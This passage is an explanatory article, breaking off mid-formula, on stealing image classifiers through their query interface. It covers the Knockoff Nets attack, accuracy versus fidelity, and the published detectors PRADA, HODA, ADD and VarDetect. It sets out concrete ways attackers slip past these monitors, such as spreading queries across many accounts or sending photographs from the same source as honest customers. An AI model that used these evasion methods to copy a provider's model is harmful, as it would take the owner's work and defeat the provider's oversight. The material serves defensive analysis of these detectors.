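# Why defenses against model stealing can fail on complex image datasets with few queries, and how to test whether a defense works

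## How an image classifier is copied through its queries

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is an attack on a machine learning model that its owner keeps secret but lets customers use. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records the outputs and trains a second model to behave in the same way. The owner's classifier is called the target model, and the attacker's is called the copy, or sometimes a substitute, surrogate, clone or thief model. A good copy spares the attacker the cost of collecting images, paying experts to label them and tuning a network. Some defenses are reported to detect nearly every query an attacker sends, but the copy sometimes still scores well.

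In a hypothetical case, a company offers a classifier that recognizes 200 bird species with 76% accuracy. An attacker sends it 5,000 photographs and trains a copy on the answers, which reaches 60% accuracy. The company then installs a detector, and the attacker starts again. The detector flags 4,950 of the 5,000 queries, a detection rate of 99%, but the new copy still reaches 57% accuracy. Both figures can be correct because several steps lie between the detector flagging a query and the copy learning from the answer.

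### The attack, step by step

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz presented a widely used version of the attack in *Knockoff Nets* (2019). *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) ran it as one of two extraction attacks. The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture, its training images or even what its output classes mean.

The attacker first chooses images. In the simplest variant, the attacker draws them at random from a large public collection, such as ImageNet's standard training set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of them will be unrelated to the target's task. For example, a bird classifier may receive many photographs of dogs. The number of images the attacker sends is the query budget.

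The target then returns an answer for each image. A soft label gives a probability for every class, so a classifier of 200 species returns 200 numbers that add up to one. A hard label gives only the top class. Each image and its answer become one training example, and the attacker never needs the true label.

Training follows. The attacker takes a pretrained model, that is, a publicly available network that has already learned from a large image collection, and adjusts it until its outputs resemble the recorded answers. If pₖ(x) is the probability that the target gives to class k for image x, and qₖ(x) is the copy's probability for the same class, training minimizes the cross-entropy

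loss(x) = − Σₖ pₖ(x) · log qₖ(x)

averaged over all the images sent. For any one image the loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities coincide. With a hard label only one term of the sum survives, and the copy learns nothing about how the target ranked the other classes.

Orekondy and colleagues tested their copies on images the target's owner had held back. After 60,000 random ImageNet queries, the copy of a bird classifier reached 68.0% accuracy, against the target's 76.5%. The figures were 75.4% and 78.8% for a classifier of general objects, and 66.5% and 74.9% for one of indoor scenes. The bird result is surprising because only about 1% of the bird species had a counterpart among the ImageNet categories. For species missing from the attacker's images, the pairs of image and answer made no sense to a human, yet the copy recognized many of those birds at test time. A plausible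 reason is that a soft label scores even an irrelevant picture against all 200 classes, so thousands of these labels together give the copy useful information about every class.

The copying in these experiments also worked partly because both the targets and the copies began as networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they had a good deal in common before the first query. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the Knockoff attacker as weaker than those of earlier work because it knows so little about the target. The attacker is otherwise well equipped, with complete probability vectors, unlimited computing power and public pretrained networks.

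Returning only hard labels made the copy less accurate but did not prevent copying. On the general-objects task, the copy kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy it reached with full probabilities. It kept 91% when the classifier returned the top two probabilities, 96% with the top five, and 99% with all probabilities rounded to two decimals.

Sixty thousand queries is also a lot, ten times the number of images the owner used to train the bird classifier. To reduce the number needed, Orekondy and colleagues added an adaptive variant that groups the attacker's images by category and learns from the target's answers which categories to draw from next. It favors images on which the target is confident, and can also reward variety among the answers and images on which the copy's output still differs from the target's. On the bird task, this variant matched the best accuracy of random selection with 10,000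 queries instead of 60,000. But in that experiment the pool of images included the target's training photographs, which the method could learn to pick out. When the pool held only ImageNet or another public collection, the gains over random selection were mostly small.

This kind of attack is inexpensive. Orekondy and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, when such services charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries. They spent $30 on queries and made a copy that reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

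### Accuracy and fidelity

Two different scores can express how good a copy is. Take N test images, and let yᵢ be the true label of image xᵢ, f(xᵢ) the target's top class and g(xᵢ) the copy's. With 1{…} equal to one when the statement in braces holds and to zero otherwise,

accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{g(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)}

Accuracy is the share of images that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which the copy and target give the same label, right or wrong. If the target makes no mistakes, the two scores are equal. Otherwise they can differ, because reproducing the target's errors raises fidelity but lowers accuracy, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). Suppose the target and copy each get 80 of 100 images right. If they fail on the same 20 and give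 the same wrong labels, fidelity is 100%. If they fail on entirely different images, fidelity is 60%.

Which score matters depends on what the attacker wants. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft, where the attacker wants a working classifier without paying for its development, from reconnaissance, where the copy helps to prepare a further attack on the target. Accuracy can be enough for theft, but an attacker looking for images that fool the target needs a copy that gets the same images wrong. Jagielski and colleagues class Knockoff Nets as an attack that aims for accuracy, though its test of the commercial service measured a mix of accuracy and agreement with the target, because the service itself supplied the test labels and the researchers then screened them by hand.

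In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no measure of success that all of them reported.

### The images an attacker may hold

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the images available to the attacker, and their four groups are useful for reading claims about defenses.

Original images are the target's training images or others from the same source, such as an unused half of the same dataset. Same-subject images show the same kind of thing but come from a different source, such as bird photos from another collection. Unrelated images come from a general collection with no intended connection to the task. Synthetic images come from a generator or from small alterations to a few real images.

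Papers on detection often use a coarser division between in-distribution images, which resemble the target's training data, and out-of-distribution images, which do not. Original images are in-distribution, unrelated images are mostly out-of-distribution, and same-subject images can be either.

In practice, these kinds of query images overlap. ImageNet counts as an unrelated source, yet it includes 42% of the classes in the general-objects task above. Attacks described as using no real data often rely on generators trained on real data. Attacks with the same name can also use different kinds of images. The original Knockoff Nets attack of 2019 sent mostly public photographs from other collections, whereas *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* reserved 20% of each dataset for its Knockoff Nets attacker, which makes the queries original data. A detector that looks for unfamiliar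 images faces a very different task in those two settings.

According to *D-ADD* (2025), attackers typically have little or none of the target's training data, so they use substitute or generated images. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that two well-known generator-based attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. The older technique of altering a few seed images had worked only on small datasets. An attacker with a few thousand queries and a demanding task will therefore most likely send real photographs, which may look much like an honest customer's.

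### The datasets that recur

Six public datasets appear again and again in the experiments on copying and its prevention.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Finer everyday categories, same image size | 100 | 500 |
| CINIC-10 | The CIFAR-10 classes, enlarged with shrunken ImageNet pictures | 10 | 9,000 |
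| Caltech-256 | General objects | 256 | about 91 |
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 200 | about 30 |
| Indoor-67 | Indoor scenes | 67 | about 213 |

The last three counts are averages for the training sets that Orekondy and colleagues used, and other papers divide the same collections differently.

Whether a query budget is small depends on the dataset. Spread evenly, 5,000 queries amount to 500 per class on CIFAR-10, 25 on CUB-200 and fewer than 20 on Caltech-256. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a raw query count ignores how hard the target is to copy, and that a count relative to the size of the target or its training set would be more informative. They also found a strong preference for easy datasets, with CIFAR-10 used as a target dataset in 38 of the 47 papers and CIFAR-100 in only 8. CIFAR-10 has ten well-separated classes of tiny images, so good results on it are weak evidence of how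 an attack or defense will perform on the 200 kinds of bird in CUB-200.

### Where defenses intervene

Defenses fall into four families according to the point at which they act: monitoring queries, perturbing outputs, watermarking, and raising the cost of queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions the first three.

A detector monitors incoming queries, individually or by account, for signs of copying. It hinders the attacker only if a person or an automated system acts on the alarm, for instance by blocking the account or changing the responses it receives.

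In the second family of defenses, the provider tries to spoil the copy's training by returning distorted probabilities or wrong labels, either to everyone or only to users a detector has flagged. Honest customers who receive these altered answers get a less reliable service, and Zhao and colleagues describe the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful as critical.

A provider can also deter stealing by raising prices, limiting the number of queries or requiring customers to complete a computation before each answer. These measures are less effective when the attacker needs few queries. At the prices that Orekondy and colleagues cite, 5,000 queries cost five to ten dollars. Even if the provider raised prices a hundredfold, the attacker would pay at most $1,000, and honest customers would face the same rates.

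The last family of defenses is used to prove ownership after a model has been copied. For example, the owner can build an unusual behavior, called a watermark, into the target model and later look for it in a suspect model. A watermark may help in a dispute, but it does not prevent copying.

### Why the copy may survive detection

In the invented bird case, the detector missed 50 queries. With one photograph per species, those queries could cover at most a quarter of the 200 species, so the unflagged answers alone are unlikely to have been enough for the copy to reach 57%. Several other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

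1. Detection comes late or covers only part of the attack, so the attacker has already collected enough good answers when the defense takes effect.
2. The response to an alarm is weak, and flagged queries still bring back answers from which a network can learn.
3. The copy hardly needed the target, because the pretrained model and the attacker's own images did most of the work.
4. The complexity of the dataset makes attack queries harder to tell from honest ones, or changes how much harm altered answers do to the copy.
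5. Accuracy misleads, either because the copy gets images right without resembling the target or because the target itself is too weak for a gap of a few points to mean much.
6. Chance or an error in the experiment produced the result, such as one lucky training run or test images that had slipped in among the queries.

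## How detectors recognize copying, and what a detection rate counts

A 99% detection rate can mean that a detector flags 99% of attack images or 99% of attacking accounts. The detector in the bird example flagged 99% of the attack images, which left the attacker with 50 unflagged answers. A detector that flags 99% of attacking accounts misses one attacker in a hundred, and that attacker collects all 5,000 answers unnoticed.

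### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors reduce an image, or a series of images from one account, to a single score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags everyone has a detection rate of 100%.

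Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve. This area, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest case. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Below 0.5, honest cases tend to get more suspicious scores than attacks.

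Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of attacks, then counts how many honest cases it also flags. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and its extended version, *D-ADD*, instead count honest queries as the "positive" ones. Their "false positive rate at 95%" is therefore the share of attack queries that get through when the detector accepts 95% of honest queries. A value of 10% means that the detector catches 90% of attack queries and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive.

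### PRADA: distances between an account's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for attackers who have few real images and generate the rest. These attackers typically alter a handful of seed images by a fixed step, so many of their queries lie at nearly the same distance from an earlier one. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between honest users' queries to do the same.

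For each new image, PRADA finds the closest earlier image from the same account among those to which the target gave the same class. It records the distance, computed pixel by pixel. To save memory it stores only images that lie far enough from the ones it already holds. Once an account has produced more than 100 distances, PRADA discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve. With the distances sorted from smallest to largest as d₁ to dₙ and their mean written as m, the test computes

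W = (Σᵢ aᵢ · dᵢ)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − m)²

where the constants aᵢ come from the values one would expect in a sorted sample from a bell curve. W lies between 0 and 1, and PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold that the owner chooses.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one of 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). On digits, PRADA caught all three attacks they ran, without a false alarm. It detected two of them after 120 to 140 queries and the third, which starts with thousands of random images, after 5,560. On traffic signs, PRADA missed one of four attacks at the threshold that produced no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The 0.1% false positive rate that Juuti and colleagues report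 for the stricter threshold excludes the simulated car's queries.

Juuti and colleagues measured false alarms per block of queries, rather than per image or per account. They cut each honest client's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks of 50 and counted the blocks with at least one alarm. At an intermediate threshold for traffic signs, 0.6% of blocks had one. If alarms occurred independently across blocks, about half of all honest clients would trigger at least one during their 6,000 queries. Alarms probably cluster, because the test keeps distances from earlier queries, so the true share is likely to be lower. Even so, a provider that suspends an account at its first alarm needs the rate per account.

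The fast detections came when the attacker switched from real seed images to synthetic ones, or shortly after. They are good evidence that PRADA recognizes synthetic queries of this type, but provide little evidence about whether it would detect an attacker who sends only real photographs, as in Knockoff Nets.

Two later groups tried this. *D-ADD* queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing and a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images. The attack queries scored slightly lower on the Shapiro-Wilk test than honest ones, but the two sets of distances had much the same shape. *D-ADD* then replaced 10%, 20% and 30% of the CIFAR-100 images with real CIFAR-10 images. The results hardly changed, although mixing two sources should disturb a bell curve. On the unmixed CIFAR-10 attack, PRADA's AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. PRADA did much better on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower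 queried with indoor scenes, where the AUROC reached 0.975, so it can sometimes detect attacks that use real photographs.

Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, counted accounts instead. After 500 queries per account on a CIFAR-10 classifier, PRADA flagged more than 94% of the accounts that sent altered seed images, but only 4.4% of those that sent CIFAR-100 images and 1.6% of those that sent shrunken ImageNet images. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it flagged none of the accounts that sent real photographs, even after 1,000 queries each.

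The 4.4% result came with a fairly high AUROC of 0.857. The detection rate was low because the threshold was lenient enough to let almost every honest account pass, and most attackers passed too. The two groups also disagree about which attack is harder to detect. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found fair separation when CIFAR-100 images were used to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier, but an AUROC of only 0.126 for the reverse attack with 1,000 queries. In *D-ADD* the reverse attack was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.855. The groups used different networks and different numbers of queries, and PRADA's score seems to depend heavily on such details when the images are real. Synthetic images can also escape PRADA. *ES Attack* (2020), a paper that proposes an attack, reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 generated digits.

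### Sorting images one at a time

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues trained a second classifier to decide whether an image belongs to the target model's task, and proposed placing it in front of the target as a filter. The filter checks each image separately and keeps no record of accounts.

The detector is a ResNet-101, a large image network pretrained on ImageNet, with its internal layers frozen and its last layer replaced by a logistic regression that turns the network's description of an image into a probability that the image comes from outside the task. It was trained on the target's own training images as examples of honest queries and 90,000 ImageNet pictures as examples of attack queries. It was then tested on the target's test images as honest queries and 10,000 other ImageNet pictures as attack queries.

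| Target's task | Class labels shared with ImageNet | Attack images flagged | Honest images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (Caltech-256) | 42% | 63% | 44% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 1% | 93% | 7% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | none | 96% | 4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | none | 99% | 1% |
| Eye disease in retina photographs | none | 99% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 99%" comes from the traffic signs and the retina photographs. Detection clearly fails on Caltech-256, and Atli and colleagues write that this detector is unsuitable for deployment. Two of three existing methods for spotting unfamiliar images caught more of the attack there, 87% and 88%, when they were also allowed to flag 44% of honest images. But no provider could accept so many false alarms, and when the three methods could flag at most 5% of honest images, they caught only 5% to 13% of the attack.

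Atli and colleagues attribute the result to the overlap between Caltech-256 and ImageNet, and the order of the table supports this explanation. But shared labels probably explain only part of the result. The detector's training set left out the target classes that ImageNet also contains, so an honest user's photograph from one of those classes resembles the attack examples more than the honest ones. If honest users' photographs were spread evenly over the target classes, and the detector flagged all those from the omitted classes and no others, it would flag 42% of them, close to the 44% observed.

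Shared classes probably explain only part of why the detector missed attack images. About 108 of Caltech's 256 labels (42%) also appear in ImageNet, which is roughly a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. If the detector had missed every ImageNet image from those classes and caught all the others, it would have caught about 89% of the attack images, but it caught 63%. One Caltech label may match several ImageNet labels, which would narrow the gap somewhat. The rest of the gap probably arises because the two datasets are broadly similar, as both consist of ordinary photographs of everyday things.

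Some of the high rates may also overstate the detector's ability to recognize copying. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB pictures measure 32 × 32 pixels, and Atli and colleagues enlarged them to 224 × 224. Enlarging makes pictures blurry, so the detector could have distinguished them from ImageNet photographs by sharpness alone. This doubt does not apply to the bird pictures, because both sets were full-sized photographs and the detector still caught 93%.

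Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also object that the owner trained the detector on the same collection the attacker used, which no owner could count on in practice. Atli and colleagues had already partly addressed this by also testing the detector on 20,000 pictures from another public collection, OpenImages. The detector flagged 61% of attack images for Caltech-256, barely different from before, and the rates for the other four tasks did not change. A detector trained on one broad collection of photographs can therefore recognize images from another. An attacker who sends only bird photographs to a bird classifier would be a much harder test.

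### HODA: how late the network learns an image

During training, a network's label for some images settles almost at once, while its label for others keeps changing until late. HODA, a detector by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses this difference to detect copying. It keeps copies of the target saved at several points during training and runs each incoming image through all of them. An image's hardness is the number of the first saved copy from which its label never changes again, whether or not that label is correct. With eleven copies numbered 0 to 10, an image that gets the label "owl" from copy 3 onward has hardness 3, even if the bird is a hawk.

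HODA then counts how many of an account's images fall at each level of hardness. It compares this histogram with a reference histogram from honest images by computing

distance = 1 − Cov(u, r) / (σᵤ · σᵣ)

where u and r are the account's and the reference's shares at each level, Cov is their covariance and σ their standard deviations. The distance is 0 when the two histograms rise and fall together and can reach 2 when they run in opposite directions. To set the threshold, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew 40,000 random series of honest images and took the largest distance that any of them produced. The owner therefore needs no examples of attacks.

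Each test simulated 10,000 honest accounts and 10,000 attackers. After 100 queries per account, the version with eleven saved copies flagged every attacker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including those who sent real photographs, and 0.02% of honest accounts. The version with five saved copies flagged about 94% of the attackers who sent real photographs on CIFAR-10 after 100 queries, and 99% after 200. On CUB-200 and Caltech-256, with ImageNet pictures as queries, the eleven-copy version flagged every attacker after 100 queries.

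In the Caltech results, Atli and colleagues caught 63% of the ImageNet pictures sent to the classifier, with 44% false alarms, while HODA caught all the attackers with almost none. Much of this difference can come from what each rate counts, which is images for Atli and accounts for HODA. If the Atli detector were used on accounts of 100 images each, it would flag on average 63 images from an attacker and 44 from an honest customer. If the images are independent, these counts would typically vary by about five in either direction. A rule that suspends any account with 54 or more flagged images would then catch about 97% of attackers and wrongly suspend about 3% of honest customers.

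This gain depends on knowing which queries come from the same attacker. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and calculate that 50,000 queries at 100 per account would take 500 accounts. At the same rate, 5,000 queries would take only 50 accounts. A detector that evaluates each image separately is unaffected by the number of accounts, but it cannot combine weak evidence across images.

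### ADD: comparing recent queries class by class

ADD, the account-aware detector of Mei and colleagues, also tracks each account, but keeps only a sliding window of its latest queries. It describes images by their features, the numbers the target computes internally just before it assigns a class. After training, the owner stores the average features of each class and their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. In effect, ADD treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions.

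When a query arrives, ADD adds it to the account's window and sorts the images there by the class the target predicts for them. For each class k in the window it measures how far the account's cloud lies from the training cloud:

dₖ = ‖μₖ − mₖ‖² + tr(Σₖ + Sₖ − 2(ΣₖSₖ)^½)

Here μₖ and Σₖ are the average and covariance of the training images, mₖ and Sₖ are those of the account's images, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the centers of the clouds lie apart, and the second when their shapes differ. The score for the whole window is

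score = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · dₖ

where nₖ of the window's N images belong to class k. The owner raises the threshold until the defended target loses almost no accuracy on honest test images, in these experiments about one part in ten thousand.

Comparing queries class by class protects customers with narrow interests from being mistaken for attackers. If someone sends only owls to a bird classifier, the overall average of their queries is far from that of all 200 species, but the owls should still resemble those in the training set. When Mei and colleagues replaced the class-wise comparison with a single overall one, the detector did poorly on honest users who sent only a few classes.

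With windows of 8 to 32 images, ADD completely separated attack queries from honest test images on four of five targets, including CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it needed a window of 256 and still missed 11% of attack queries at a 5% false positive rate. When there are many classes, a window holds few images of each, which makes the class averages and covariances unreliable.

*D-ADD* added a step that moves each image's features toward the average of the class the target predicts, and moves them further when the target is more confident. An honest user's image from an unusual camera should then end up near the features of the correct class, while an unrelated image should move little because the target is unsure about it. With this change, the missed share on CIFAR-100 fell to 4.8% with a window of only 32.

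### When attackers send the same images as customers

All four designs depend on a difference between attackers' queries and honest customers' queries. Mei and colleagues' "fundamental assumption" is that honest queries are on the whole more similar to the training data, and that the target's features capture the difference. HODA and the Atli detector rely on the same idea. PRADA relies on it more loosely, because it compares an account's queries only with one another, but it still needs honest queries to be distributed differently from attack queries.

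Suppose that the assumption is false and attackers draw their images from exactly the same source as honest customers. Let A be the set of all query series that trigger an alarm under some rule, and let P(A) be the probability that a customer produces one of them. An attacker produces one with the same probability, so

detection rate = P(A) = false positive rate

for every possible rule. To catch 99% of the attackers, the provider would have to flag 99% of its customers. Longer observation does not help, because a series of 1,000 queries from an attacker is then just as ordinary as a single one. Accumulating evidence over an account can magnify a small difference, but it needs a difference to start with.

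*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of accounts that copy advanced general-purpose AI models. If these accounts pass on real users' requests, their queries can follow the same statistical pattern as honest customers' queries, and then no monitor that sees only queries can tell the two groups apart. Some honest customers also look like copiers, such as a company that benchmarks a model from ten accounts.

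*D-ADD* argues that someone with enough images from the target's own source would have no need to steal, since they could train a comparable model another way. This is reasonable if the images come with labels, but for many tasks the labels are the expensive part, and an attacker may own thousands of bird photographs without knowing the species. Atli and colleagues point out that public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabeled images for almost any subject, and conclude that a realistic attacker can evade every detector of unfamiliar images, including their own. The assumption that attackers lack images like the target's therefore seems safer for specialized material, such as retina photographs, than for birds or household objects.

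### Honest customers with unfamiliar images

The assumption can also fail for honest customers. Most tests use the target's own test images to represent them, which favors the detector because those images come from the same source as the training set. Real customers use different cameras and have different interests, and their images have different backgrounds.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues checked this with STL-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10. They removed the one class that CIFAR-10 lacks, shrank the images to CIFAR-10's size and simulated 10,000 honest accounts that sent them. HODA flagged 5.27% of these accounts after 100 queries, compared with 0.02% of the accounts that sent CIFAR-10 test images. They add that a looser threshold brings the share of honest accounts flagged close to zero and hardly affects detection. But a provider would have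 to choose that threshold in advance, without knowing how unusual its future customers' images will be.

The same STL-10 accounts always triggered an alarm when they queried a CIFAR-100 classifier. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues count these alarms as correct because they assume that only attackers send images from outside a model's task. A customer who tried out the service with such images would also be counted as an attacker.

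Mei and colleagues ran similar tests on ADD, and *D-ADD* repeated them with the feature adjustment. The honest queries were images from USPS, a set of digits from a different source, for the digit classifier and images from STL-10 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. In some tests, the honest queries covered only three of the classes. The attack queries were pictures of clothing for the digit classifier and CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the share of attack queries that went undetected when the threshold let 95% of honest queries pass.

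| Target | Honest customers' images | PRADA | ADD | ADD with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Test images | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits | USPS, all ten digits | 100.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Digits | USPS, three digits | 25.1% | 14.5% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | 49.2% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | 20.4% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

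ADD handles unfamiliar honest images much better than PRADA, though it no longer separates the two groups perfectly. The adjustment, which was meant for this situation, helped with digits but made the results on STL-10 slightly worse. In PRADA's CIFAR-10 results, the attack was the same in all three rows, but the undetected share fell from 95.5% to 20.4% when the honest customers changed. A detection rate at a fixed false positive rate therefore depends on the honest customers as well as the attack.

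The calculation sets a new threshold for each group of honest customers, so that 95% of that group's queries always pass. The results therefore show how well someone who knows both groups can tell them apart. A provider would want to know how many false alarms STL-10 customers would face under a threshold chosen with CIFAR-10 test images. HODA's 5.27% measures this, but these results do not.

### What an alarm is worth

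Even with a false positive rate of a few percent, most flagged accounts can be honest, because honest customers hold most of the accounts. If a service has 10,000 accounts, 1% of them malicious, and its detector flags 99% of malicious accounts and 5% of honest ones, it flags 99 of the 100 attackers and 495 of the 9,900 honest customers. Only one in six of the 594 flagged accounts belongs to an attacker.

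In general, if a share π of accounts is malicious, d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flagged accounts that are malicious = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

When attackers are rare, this result depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% in the example would add one attacker to the list and leave the 495 honest customers on it. If only one account in a thousand is malicious, about one alarm in fifty is for an attacker.

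The share of HODA's alarms that are correct depends heavily on which images represent honest customers' queries. HODA's reported false positive rate is 0.02% with CIFAR-10 test images and 5.27% with STL-10 images. If 1% of accounts were malicious and all of them were detected, about 98% of flagged accounts would belong to attackers at the first rate, but only about 16% at the second. The simulations used equal numbers of attackers and honest customers, and in such a population even a 5% false positive rate would leave about 95% of alarms correct.

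## What happens between detection and a worse copy

Detecting an attack makes the copy worse only if the provider then withholds answers the attacker would have used or replaces them with answers that mislead the training. The protection therefore depends on how many correct answers the attacker still receives and how the altered ones affect a network trained on them. Here, a correct answer is the one the undefended target would have given, even if the target is wrong about the image.

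### Answers that leak before the defense acts

Correct answers leak in two ways. A detector that follows accounts needs some number w of queries before it can act, and every answer up to that point is correct. After that it flags a share d of the queries and misses the rest. If an attacker spreads a budget of B queries evenly over A accounts, and each account sends at least w queries, then

correct answers = A·w + (1 − d)·(B − A·w)

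The table applies this to an attacker with one account and a detector that acts after 100 queries and then flags 99% of them.

| Query budget | Correct answers before the detector acts | Correct answers missed afterward | Correct share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 4 | 21% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 49 | 3.0% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 499 | 1.2% |

During the delay alone, the attacker gets answers to 20% of the queries in the smallest attack and 0.2% in the largest. HODA's main tests on real photographs also ran detection after 100 queries per account, which is fast for an attack of 50,000 images but slow for one of 500. If the attacker splits those 500 queries evenly among five accounts, each account stops at 100 and the detector never acts.

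A shorter window reduces the delay. The defense in *D-ADD* returns random labels for queries that the ADD detector flags, and its windows hold only 16 or 32 images. Each new account's window starts out full of the target's own training images, to prevent false alarms for legitimate new users. An attacker's first few queries probably escape detection too, because most of the window is still training images. *D-ADD* argues that evading the detector with many accounts would take thousands of them, since a Knockoff Nets attack needs 6 million queries. But the Knockoff Nets attacks in the same paper used between 15,620 and 60,000 queries. If each account could send 16 queries, half a window of 32, before its score crossed the threshold, an attacker would need 32 accounts to send 500 queries.

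Human review adds more delay. At ten queries a second, a 5,000-image attack takes less than nine minutes, so it will probably finish before anyone looks at the alarm.

### What a blocked attacker keeps

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) measured what an attacker can still learn when a detector blocks accounts automatically. The detector, VarDetect, keeps each account's latest 100 queries and compares their distribution with that of the target's training images. It first checks an account after 100 queries and stops answering any account that exceeds the threshold.

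The targets were classifiers of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN). One attacker sent the targets random ImageNet photographs. Another started with a limited number of images from the target's own domain and altered them step by step. The table gives the accuracy of the attackers' copies.

| Target | Attacker's images | No defense, 10,000 queries | No defense, 100,000 queries | With blocking |
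|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | ImageNet | 65.1% | 79.6% | 10.0% |
| Clothing | Altered real images | 80.9% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Traffic signs | ImageNet | 53.0% | 85.7% | 7.4% |
| Traffic signs | Altered real images | 74.0% | 90.4% | 54.1% |
| House numbers | ImageNet | 65.3% | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| House numbers | Altered real images | 57.2% | 71.1% | 41.4% |

Blocking ruined the copies made with ImageNet photographs. The copies made from altered real images kept between 58% and 89% of the accuracy they reached with 100,000 queries, even though VarDetect caught this attack on all three targets. On clothing, the copy still scored 75.5% after VarDetect caught the attacker and further queries were blocked.

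This is probably because the second attacker's early queries were real pictures of clothing, signs or digits. A small network starting from random weights can learn a lot from a few answers about relevant images, but almost nothing from a similar number about unrelated ones. How useful the leaked answers are therefore depends on the images as well as the number of answers, and an attacker with relevant images loses least from being blocked late.

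These are easy targets with 10 or 43 classes, and the smallest undefended attack used 10,000 queries, so the results don't show how blocking would affect a 500-query attack on a bird classifier. The figures also leave some doubt about how much blocking would affect honest customers, because Pal and colleagues give the blocking threshold as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another, with the same accuracies. At 0.25, VarDetect also raised alarms for honest users who sent kinds of clothing or traffic sign that weren't in the training set, while at 0.5 it let them through and still caught all the attacks.

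Accuracy also doesn't fully measure the harm a blocked attacker can do. Pal and colleagues used the copies to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, and tested them on the target. The blocked ImageNet copies of the clothing classifier were right only 10% to 12% of the time, which is close to guessing, yet 54% to 57% of their adversarial examples fooled the target. For undefended copies made with 100,000 queries, the figure was 79% to 83%. Some of the blocked copies' success may come from the alterations themselves, which could confuse the target whichever network produced them. Even so, the defense protected the target from adversarial examples far less than the copies' low accuracy suggests.

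### Why few queries make a weak test

A provider could act sooner, but an early decision rests on less evidence. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, describe the problem formally for language models, with a detector that examines a window of text queries from one or several accounts. Let P_b be the distribution of honest queries, P_a that of attack queries and ρ the attacker's share of the traffic. A window of n queries is then a sample from the mixture

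(1 − ρ)·P_b + ρ·P_a

The detector should flag as many windows containing attack queries as possible while flagging at most a fixed share of purely honest ones. Liu and colleagues convert each query into a vector, then transform the vectors again. They compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the distance between the average of the transformed vectors in the window and the average for past honest traffic. They set the threshold for flagging a window by comparing honest windows with one another, so they need no examples of attacks.

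Averages mix in proportion, which gives a simple rule for how dilution weakens the signal:

MMD²(mixture, P_b) = ρ² · MMD²(P_a, P_b)

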